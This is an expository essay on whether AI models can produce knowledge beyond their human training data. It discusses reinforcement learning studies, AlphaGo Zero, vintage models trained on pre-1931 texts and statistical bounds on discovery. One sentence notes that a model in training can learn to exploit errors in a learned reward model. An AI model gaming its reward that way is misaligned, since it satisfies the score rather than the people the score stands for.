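An AI model learns most of what it takes from people during pretraining, including facts, grammar, programming languages and many worked solutions, along with people's mistakes. Developers then train the model on a much smaller set of good answers to the kinds of requests they expect, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Experts write some of these answers, and stronger models generate others.

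A small set of examples can improve a model a lot. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, gave a model synthetic cases of failed AI training runs and scored its diagnoses. After 1,200 correct demonstrations, the model scored 0.785 out of 1 on the hard cases, up from about 0.31. A very short run of reinforcement learning without demonstrations left the score at about 0.31. Reinforcement learning after the demonstrations added 0.22 percentage points on familiar types of case, which could be chance, and 0.33 on unfamiliar ones. But the model had already nearly solved the benchmark after the demonstrations, and this reinforcement learning lasted only 60 training steps.

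Reinforcement learning needs a way to score a model's attempts, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two. To make a model helpful and harmless, developers collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as scores. To improve reasoning, mathematics and coding, they use a verifier, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends verifiers wherever a task allows them. A verifier gives the same score every time, whereas a model in training can learn to exploit errors in the second model's predictions.

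People still shape what a model can learn from its own trials. Suppose a model learns to repair software. People wrote the program, the bug report, and the tests that define a successful repair, and they decided that the bug was worth fixing. They also built the tools the model uses, such as the compiler. The model may find a repair nobody showed it, but it didn't have to work out what a good repair is.

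A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, while a 500-word written solution carries about 3,000 bits, at the usual estimate of one bit per letter of English. The verifier determines which attempts the training procedure reinforces, but the content of those attempts has to come from the model. Researchers disagree about whether those attempts can contain anything the model did not learn in pretraining.

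### Facts and procedures

Models learn both facts and procedures in pretraining. A fact, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, answers one question or a few, while a procedure answers many questions of the same kind. For example, the slope of a line through two points is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), so a line through (1, 2) and (4, 11) has a slope of 9/3, or 3. The same steps work for pairs of points that nobody has ever written down, so a model can use this inherited method to give answers that appear nowhere in its training data.

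In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated which documents a model draws on to answer factual questions and reasoning questions. They used two Command R models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model answered 40 questions of each kind. The reasoning questions were simple math problems involving two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes, or linear equations.

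The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, retrain the model, and see how much less likely the answer becomes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the result with influence functions:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L.

∇L describes how training on the document would change the model's parameters, and ∇f describes how sensitive the answer is to changes in them. H measures how strongly the rest of the training data holds the parameters in place. A document has a large influence if it moves the parameters in a direction that matters for the answer and the rest of the data does little to prevent it. The team calculated this influence for 5 million pretraining documents.

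For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The team found steps of the answers to 13 of 20 arithmetic questions in lower-ranked documents, so missing data does not explain the difference. Documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others, and many of them explained how to calculate a slope. With the larger model, the top 100 documents for every slope question included some that gave the method in code or mathematics.

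Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures rather than retrieving answers. The 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data, so the models could also have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the slope documents support their view. *Under the Influence* (2026), which tests influence functions on pretraining data, raises the more general worry that a document can rank highly because it shares some incidental feature with the question. Ruis and colleagues had partly checked for this with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and these mostly did not show the same pattern.

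Later researchers have tried to supply procedures deliberately. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trained models on abstract, structured data with no facts about the world, and found that the models then learned more from ordinary text, code and mathematics. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) extracted procedures from records of earlier problem-solving and let models look them up while working on new problems, which improved their results in mathematics, science and coding. Both results suggest that a model can acquire some of its reasoning skill separately from its facts.

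This is mostly applying a known method to a new case, the second point on the scale from recall to new concepts. Ruis's questions were too easy to show whether models can go further.

### Go without human games

The clearest case of AI learning without human examples is almost a decade old and comes from the board game Go. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, did start with human games, and one of its neural networks learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs from about 30 million positions. The program then improved by playing against itself, and during matches it searched ahead through possible continuations. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In the second game it played a move that it estimated a human would have about a one in 10,000 chance of choosing. It chose the move because its search, guided by what it had learned from self-play,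 outweighed its prediction of what a human would play.

David Silver and colleagues then removed the human games. AlphaGo Zero, which they described in *Nature* in 2017, began by playing at random. A single network took the board position as input and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations. This search usually found better moves than the network's first guess, so training adjusted the network's probabilities towards the moves the search selected, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result, which made later searches better.

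After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. Master had started from human games and had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. The team also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human play. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

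In those few days, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that Go players had developed over centuries, then came to favor some previously unknown variations. It learned from far more games than a person could play. Someone playing ten games a day would take more than 1,300 years to play its 4.9 million.

DeepMind still supplied a good deal:

- the rules, which the program also used to simulate moves during its search
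- the scoring system that decides who has won
- the knowledge that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference
- a network design suited to grids
- the search algorithm and the learning procedure.

People had also invented Go, so AlphaGo Zero shows that a system can learn without human examples of good play, but not that it can learn without human knowledge.

Go suits this approach unusually well because every game produces a winner, so even two random players generate a useful score. A model that produced random words would almost never write a correct proof, so it would have nothing to learn from. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They argue that pretraining makes success likely enough for reinforcement learning to begin, but may also keep the model close to what it already knows.

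### New ability, or rare successes made common?

Yue and colleagues tested this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If training raises the success rate to 50%, the single-attempt score rises by 49 points, while pass@256 rises by less than eight. A user would notice a large improvement, even though the model could already produce the solution before training.

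In one run by Yue and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the share of training problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved in a single attempt (pass@1) from 9.9% to 42.5%. The share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On new problems of the same kind, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. They also compared which of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition each model could solve at all. The base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solved 23, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing successes more common and loses some of the rarest ones.

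Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score. Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the model's working for some of the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six they could judge. The coding results followed the same pattern and are better evidence, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

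How training uses scores helps explain the pattern. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so training makes the successful attempt more likely. If all eight fail, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens 92% of the time when the model's success rate is 1%, and 99.9% of the time when it is one in 10,000. As a result, the model learns least from the problems that would extend its ability the most.

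Training on a teacher's solutions can overcome this difficulty. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then continued with reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Yue and colleagues had also found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every k they tested. In both cases the new methods came from a teacher, so the model inherited them, even if it needed its own practice to use them reliably.

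Other researchers think Yue's training runs were too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in 2025 with ProRL, training a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks and taking measures to stop its answers from becoming too uniform. They reported that it learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed at every attempt. *Composition-RL* (2026) also reports higher pass@k after training on problems made by combining existing ones, but it allowed at most 32 attempts, too few to rule out rare successes in the base model.

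*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) partly supports each side. After a short training run, a model solved 29 school mathematics problems that it had previously got wrong, but the base model also solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. When the researchers continued another run for 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, which they regard as a modest improvement in reasoning. But a gain in average accuracy doesn't show that the model solved anything the base model couldn't.

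### Shortcuts that pretraining did not contain

It is hard to know whether an ordinary language model's pretraining data already contained a method. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by inventing a small language of symbols and training a model on it from scratch. The language has rules for replacing symbols. For example, *ae* can become *c* and *bc* can become *a*, so reducing *bae* to a single letter takes two steps, from *bae* to *bc* to *a*. Pretraining showed the model only single steps like these. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reaching the right final letter, with a limit of 256 tokens (here, a few symbols each) per answer. The hardest problems were too long to solve one step at a time within that limit.

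The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had started to combine steps, going straight from *bae* to *a*, and it reused many of these shortcuts on later problems. Retraining the model only on its own successful answers also produced some valid shortcuts, but many invalid ones too, because the model learned to copy every step in a successful answer, including the bad ones. Reinforcement learning also compared successes with failures, which discouraged steps that were more common in failures.

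The shortcuts still depended on pretraining, and appeared much more often when it had included long runs of reductions. Breaking up the runs while keeping about as many reductions removed the advantage. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds procedures from ingredients supplied by pretraining. If so, the shortcuts are a simple form of recombination.

They found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for the step-by-step method, with 16 attempts at each. Before, it had rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts at each. It also learned to simplify "X or (Y or Y, but not both)" to X, since "Y or Y, but not both" is always false. This simplification was never shown or required in training, and the model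 applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, is more sceptical. Yang compared 20 publicly released models, including a later version of ProRL, with their base models, and divided each improvement into finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing means reaching an answer before the token limit. Reliability means getting more of the finished answers right. Reach covers problems that the base model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the problems for which the reverse was true. On physics problems, finishing contributed an average of 1.7 percentage points, reliability 2.6 and reach 0.3. Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of four test sets.

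Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and just five held up. In most of the others, the base model succeeded when given more attempts, or the trained model failed to repeat its success. ProRL's reach rises to 6.7 points if we also count problems that the base model never solved but on which it sometimes ran out of tokens. Some of those problems might only have needed a higher token limit. All 20 models also started from versions already trained to reason at length, which left less for reinforcement learning to add.

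Yang and Abdulsalam disagree less than it seems. In Abdulsalam's experiment, the base model failed mainly because the step-by-step route did not fit in 256 tokens. Yang would probably attribute much of the improvement to the model finishing its answers. But finding a shorter route can be a real advance. Mathematicians similarly shorten proofs by turning a long argument into a lemma they can cite in one line.

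Making existing steps more reliable can also produce results that were previously out of reach. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step proof right 1% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is one in 10²⁰, so no practical number of attempts would succeed. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate for each step to 50%, the chance rises to about one in 1,000. Training makes the proof attainable even though the base model could already produce every step, as Yang found for most of the reasoning in the physics problems.

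Pass@256 can't distinguish a solution that a model never produces from one it produces extremely rarely. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts has only about a 0.03% chance of succeeding in 256. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof. The difference between adding an ability and making rare successes common is therefore one of degree, and it is more useful to ask how rare a success can be for training to still build on it. Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters. Far stronger systems proved open conjectures in 2026, so these experiments show more about how reinforcement learning works than about its limits.

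### Silver and Sutton on learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think AI will have to rely much more on its own trials. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that training on human data has produced very general systems, but that imitating people is unlikely to take AI far beyond human ability. They say that high-quality human data is running out, and that it can't contain important discoveries people haven't made yet. They expect future agents to learn mainly by acting in the world over long periods and observing the results.

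They also want AI systems to be scored on the consequences of their actions instead of on people's opinions. When people rate a system's plan before anyone has tried it, they tend to mark down good ideas they don't understand, and the system learns to avoid those ideas. A measured result, such as a patient's blood pressure or a material's strength, doesn't have this problem. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

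In a 2026 talk, Sutton argued that generative AI trained only to imitate can't do science, according to The Decoder. He described discovery as a process of variation, evaluation and selective retention, in which a system produces different options, tests them and keeps what works. Evolution and the scientific method both do this. Sutton said that AI trained only to imitate can produce variations but mainly lacks evaluation, though it can still be useful if its imitation is faster or cheaper than the original.

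Yue's results show why evaluation matters. A base model that solves two-thirds of a set of problems in 256 attempts, but only a tenth on the first, is of little use without a way to pick out the right answers.

The Context (2026) objects that Sutton's argument applies to a language model on its own, not to a system that contains one. Sutton accepts AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as examples of discovery. In such systems, a generative model can generate the variations while a proof checker or a set of tests evaluates them. FunSearch has the same structure. The objection seems right, because Sutton's three steps describe what a whole system needs, and a model that learned by imitation could do one of them. But because the system needs all three, more imitation alone is unlikely to be enough.

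Another objection is that imitation matters more to human success than Sutton allows. In a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised Henrich's argument that people have to copy skills such as Arctic seal hunting from earlier generations. Sutton agreed that they do, but considered this a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that humans share with other animals. Evidence from human culture suggests that the addition is large. AlphaProof also began with human proofs. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but Go has fixed rules, and the program could play millions of games in a few days.

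In most of science, a trial takes much longer than a simulated game of Go. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had been a day-long laboratory experiment, running them in sequence would have taken more than 13,000 years. An agent that learns from such experiments has a strong reason to start with what people already know, so that it can avoid most of the bad experiments.

Silver and Sutton accept that human data is a useful start, but they warn that AI trained on it also inherits people's errors. They suggest that an AI trained to imitate human thought using texts from 300 years ago might have explained the world in terms of Newtonian mechanics. To get beyond that, it would have had to make predictions, run experiments and learn from the results. Researchers can test part of this claim by training a vintage model only on old texts and seeing whether it can reach ideas that came later.

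## Can a model trained only on old texts reach later discoveries?

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test for general AI. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Several small teams have built similar models, called vintage models, using only old texts. In a Chinese newspaper report on this work, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, 张 (2026) concludes that AI is still some distance from a breakthrough like Einstein's. But the vintage models are so weak that we can learn little from their failures.

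### What the test would separate

Any leading model can explain general relativity, but its training data include many accounts of the theory, so the explanation doesn't show whether the model could have discovered it. Asking a modern model to pretend it is 1911 doesn't solve this problem. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such prompts do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. For example, many astronomers once attributed an oddity in Mercury's orbit to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A modern model might play down that idea without mentioning relativity, because it has learned that Vulcan does not exist.

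Hassabis's test also has an advantage over giving AI an unsolved problem, because we know that a person starting from roughly the same knowledge could reach the answer. The answer is easy to check, too. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's equations give that number. Deriving it would be a much greater achievement than writing a suggestive sentence about curved space.

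The difficulty of the test depends heavily on the cutoff date. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable to someone in a small closed room. A model with a 1911 cutoff would inherit both, but would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and find the right equations. That took Einstein until November 1915, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. A 1904 cutoff would make the test much harder, because the model would start without either idea.

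### The vintage models so far

The best-known vintage model is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a second model with the same design and computing power on text from the web. The web-trained model did better on standard tests, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar at basic language understanding and arithmetic.

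Levine and colleagues then tested whether vintage models, whose training text predates digital computers, could learn to program. Each model saw a few example Python functions and had 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than modern ones, but the larger vintage models did slightly better than the smaller ones. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by moving every letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model with 100 attempts could also make such a small change by luck.

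They suggest testing whether a vintage model could reach later inventions, including Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but report no results. In April 2026 they hoped to release a larger model that summer, at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It does not seem to have appeared by early December, so there are no scores to compare with talkie's. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie as one of the largest vintage models.

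Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tested GPT-1900, a model trained on text from before 1900, on physics. According to 张, Hla gave the model descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. It mostly failed, producing plausible scientific language without much understanding. Its best answer was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets of energy. But Newton had argued two centuries earlier that light consists of particles, so the model may have been repeating an old idea.

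GPT-1900 also lacked some of what Einstein knew, such as the quantum, which Max Planck did not introduce until December 1900. Hla later trained a sibling model on text up to 1905. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-1905*, that text covers Planck's early work but not special relativity or the photon.

The training text for a third model, TypewriterLM, stops at 1913. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained on 54 billion tokens, almost all from digitised books, and compares it with other vintage models and two modern ones. The table gives some of the results on multiple-choice school science questions. Most have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

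| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. Some of the questions may depend on science from after its cutoff, but a model at this level would be unlikely to derive general relativity, however good the physics texts in its training data were.

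### Why their failures are hard to interpret

Vintage models are limited by their training data as well as their size, because relatively little historical text is available in digital form. Luo and colleagues had to train TypewriterLM on the same text about two and a half times. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the systems that proved open conjectures in 2026.

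Much of the old text also contains many errors, because software has to transcribe it from scanned pages. In one scanned copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "the" becomes "^he". In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventionally scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI scanning tools make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

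Those inserted facts are one source of leakage, which could make a model appear to have discovered something it had read. Other sources include books misdated in library catalogues and old works with modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered their texts for anachronisms, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. If even 0.01% of talkie's training text came from after 1930, that would be 26 million tokens, or roughly 200 books.

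To check for leakage, both teams measured the probabilities their models assigned to descriptions of historical events. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Vintage models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's probabilities changed little over time. This suggests that the vintage models lack most later knowledge, but it can't show that they lack a particular idea. One leaked paragraph about curved space would barely change the average but could ruin Hassabis's test.

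Modern knowledge can also enter a model after pretraining. To make talkie hold a conversation, Levine and colleagues had a modern Claude model score its replies, then trained it on conversations with another Claude model. They acknowledge that this made its behaviour less authentic to the period. After this kind of training, an earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training TypewriterLM only on answers whose main words all appear in a source passage from before 1914, though Claude wrote some of the questions.

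Prompts can reveal even more of a later discovery. Hla gave GPT-1900 Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an accelerating elevator, which contains much of the equivalence principle. Choosing that scene was a large part of Einstein's achievement, so a model that completed the argument would have shown that it could follow a strong hint.

Hints and later text leaking into the training data make success look easier than it was, and small models and bad scans make failure more likely. A useful control would be to give the same physics problem to a model of the same size trained on modern web text. If that model can't derive Einstein's equations even with explanations of them in its training data, we can't attribute the vintage model's failure to its lack of later knowledge.

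### Judging a theory with the names hidden

Another way to limit recall is to keep the modern model and disguise the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) did this with an open 20-billion-parameter model, using three historical cases and two invented ones. In each case, the model had to choose between two competing accounts and pick the one that reinterpreted the existing theory, explaining the same observations with less machinery. One historical case set Einstein's relativity against Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which makes the same predictions but keeps an undetectable substance called the ether.

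With the names shown, the model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced the names with neutral labels, it scored 48%, about the same as guessing. They conclude that the model seemed to be recalling these episodes rather than judging them.

The results for each case make that explanation less tidy:

| Case | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
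| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two constructed cases | 83% | 25% |

Hiding the names did not fully disguise relativity, which stayed at 100% because the model could still recognise it from a famous piece of algebra. Scores fell the most on the constructed cases, even though recall of history is a poor explanation for those. Names also carry meaning, so a person who knows what "mass" and "ether" are can judge whether a theory needs them, but may be lost when they become X and Y. The test therefore shows that this model depended heavily on familiar terms, but not that it merely remembered the answers. Five cases and one fairly small model are also too few to tell us much about language models in general.

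### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues went further in a 2025 study and removed human physics from the training data. They trained an AI model on the motions of planets in many simulated solar systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. Under that law, which is the same everywhere, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. According to 张, the model learned something useful but not the law. When the researchers examined what it had learned, they found a different, incorrect law of gravity for each solar system.

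A model can fit orbits well without Newton's law, just as Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. But Newton's law also applies to tides, falling apples and satellites, while rules fitted to one solar system may fail in another. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says there "seems to be a long way to go" even for basic mechanics.

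This is good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee understanding. It is weaker evidence about how a language model would do on Hassabis's test, because the orbital model had no inherited concepts of force or mass, and its training did not reward finding one law that covered every case. Newton inherited Kepler's laws, Galileo's work on falling bodies and much of geometry. A vintage model would have all of these, and researchers could in principle ask it for a single law.

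### Zahavy's argument that language models can't leap

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that even a much larger language model trained only on old texts would fail to reach later discoveries. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that scientific invention needs abduction (proposing a new explanation for something puzzling). He considers language models good at induction (finding patterns in many examples) and increasingly good at deduction (working out what follows from given assumptions).

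Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because Newton's theory left almost no errors to learn from. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and astronomers thought an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, would explain it. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have gained little by replacing Newton's theory. Deduction could not have produced general relativity either, because it starts from axioms, and Einstein had to find them.

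Einstein found the most important one by imagining a physical experience. A person falling from a roof would feel no weight. Someone in an elevator accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects hit the floor just as they do on Earth. Zahavy concludes that AI needs to simulate physical experience to make such a leap, and that a system trained on text cannot do this. Zahavy proposes an interactive simulated world in which an AI could, for example, cut the elevator's cable and see what happens.

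On Zahavy's account, a strong enough model trained only on texts up to 1911 might pass Hassabis's test without making the main leap itself. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. A 1911 model would already have the equivalence principle, the leap that Zahavy considers most important, though it would still need some of the other requirements that Einstein had settled on by 1913, such as that gravity's own energy also produces gravity.

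Zahavy also says that ARC puzzles require abduction. The solver sees two to five pairs of coloured grids and has to guess the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. OpenAI's o3 model solved about three-quarters of one set of these puzzles in December 2024. If solving them requires abduction, language models are capable of some abduction, and Zahavy's argument has to rest on their lack of physical experience.

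Physical experience probably wasn't necessary to find the equivalence principle. Physicists had found that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity acts on, to about one part in a billion, and Newton's theory didn't explain why. This result was in print, so someone could have looked for an explanation without imagining a fall. Einstein's account describes how he found the principle, but it doesn't rule out other ways of finding it.

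Later physicists often found new concepts by looking for mathematical inconsistencies. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examines eight concepts in the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, and finds that theoretical arguments came before experiments for four of them. For example, without the Higgs particle or something like it, the theory would give impossible probabilities for certain high-energy collisions. Physicists worked this out decades before they detected the particle in 2012. Zahavy accepts that AI could plausibly find contradictions in the scientific literature, but says that finding one is different from knowing how to fix it. That is true, though a contradiction can greatly narrow the possible fixes.

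Results since January 2026 also weaken the general claim. In May, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. According to 张, Mullainathan called this a genuine conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of relying on brute force, although it also drew on ideas from the mathematical literature. Zahavy's proposal mainly concerns the physical sciences, so this result is not a direct counterexample. But Zahavy also says the need for an abductive leap is universal, and a system trained on text seems to have made at least a small one.

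Outside mathematics, *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model researched an open historical problem from start to finish, forming hypotheses along the way. Proposing an unseen event to explain surviving evidence is a clear case of abduction. It is easier than Einstein's task, because historians already know what kinds of event to look for. In July, *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduced a new test of abduction in language models and still called the ability "poorly understood".

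So Zahavy is probably wrong that language models cannot make abductive leaps at all. But none of these results introduced a new physical principle, and nobody seems to have trained a vintage model strong enough to show whether such a model could introduce one.

### Facts that appear only once

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) uses statistics to study how often a model can state something that is true but absent from its training data. It relates this frequency to the number of facts that appear in the data exactly once.

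The idea goes back to the Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, which measures how much a sample has probably missed. Suppose a botanist records 100 plants, and 30 of them belong to species recorded only once. So many single sightings suggest that many species remain unseen, and the estimated chance that the next plant is a new species is about 30%. If the botanist had seen every species many times, the estimate would be zero.

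Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had earlier applied this to false statements by language models. A well-calibrated model makes statements of each kind about as often as they occur in the world. If 30% of the facts in its training data appear only once, about 30% of its output should be statements that are not in that data. If nothing in the data makes one of these new statements more plausible than another, as Kalai and Vempala assumed, almost all of them would be false.

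Uzunoglu and colleagues change that assumption. They propose a frontier of statements that the training data make plausible without settling, such as a chemical formula that resembles known compounds. Each has at most a probability β (beta) of being true. Leaving out a small term that shrinks as the training set grows, their upper limit is

chance of a discovery ≤ β × (rate of once-seen facts + calibration error).

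If β is 0.2, the once-seen rate is 0.3 and the calibration error is 0.05, the model can devote at most 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35 of its output to the frontier. On average, at most a fifth of that will be true, so no more than about seven statements in 100 would be discoveries (0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07). At least four frontier statements would be false for every true one, so a model that makes discoveries this way also has to make mistakes.

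A model may fall well below this limit. Uzunoglu and colleagues also derive a minimum, which depends on how often the model strays from the frontier into statements with almost no chance of being true. Nobody knows β for a real science, so we cannot yet use the formula to predict how much a given model will discover.

They tested the main prediction, that more once-seen facts lead to more discoveries, on two open models of 12 and 20 billion parameters. In the materials experiment, a model had to give a crystal's exact formula from a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of the crystal's structure that left out its composition. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database, and the test formulas first appeared in a September 2025 copy. A once-seen fact was a combination of elements that occurred in only one training example, and the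 researchers varied the share of such examples from 0% to 100%.

In the genomics experiment, the models had to find one change to a 200-letter DNA sequence that would produce a specified pattern of activity in three types of human cell. A training sequence counted as once-seen if no other overlapped with more than 150 of its letters. Both models gave steadily more correct answers in both experiments as the share of once-seen examples rose. In a separate check on materials, false answers also rose, as the theory predicts.

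Training sets with more once-seen combinations usually also have more variety, which could explain the improvement. To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues built training sets that each had 10,000 examples of the same 5,000 combinations of elements, and changed only how often each combination appeared. Correct answers still rose with the share of once-seen combinations. However, the sets also differed in how evenly the examples were spread, which might have had some effect. In the set with no once-seen combinations, every combination appeared twice. In the set with the highest share, 4,000 appeared once and the other 1,000 appeared six times each.

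Training models three or five times on the same examples made the relationship disappear, apparently because the repetition left them less well calibrated. DNA sequences that a model saw only once helped it with materials only when it also trained on materials. A model trained on DNA alone did much worse at materials, no matter how many of these sequences it saw.

These experiments define "discovery" narrowly. A model succeeds only if it reproduces the exact formula or DNA change in the researchers' records, so a different material that would work just as well doesn't count. Someone already knew every right answer. The prompt also supplies much of the answer. When it gives the elements and the crystal structure, the model mainly has to find the proportions, for example to choose between water, H₂O, and hydrogen peroxide, H₂O₂. This is much closer to applying a known method to a new case than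 to discovering general relativity.

The theorem also assumes that the model learns which statements are true only from its training data, but a laboratory or a proof checker can supply more information. With the numbers above, a model alone would produce at most seven discoveries in 100 statements, mixed in with many falsehoods. A system that could test all 100 could keep only the true ones.

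## What do AI's new results in mathematics and science draw on?

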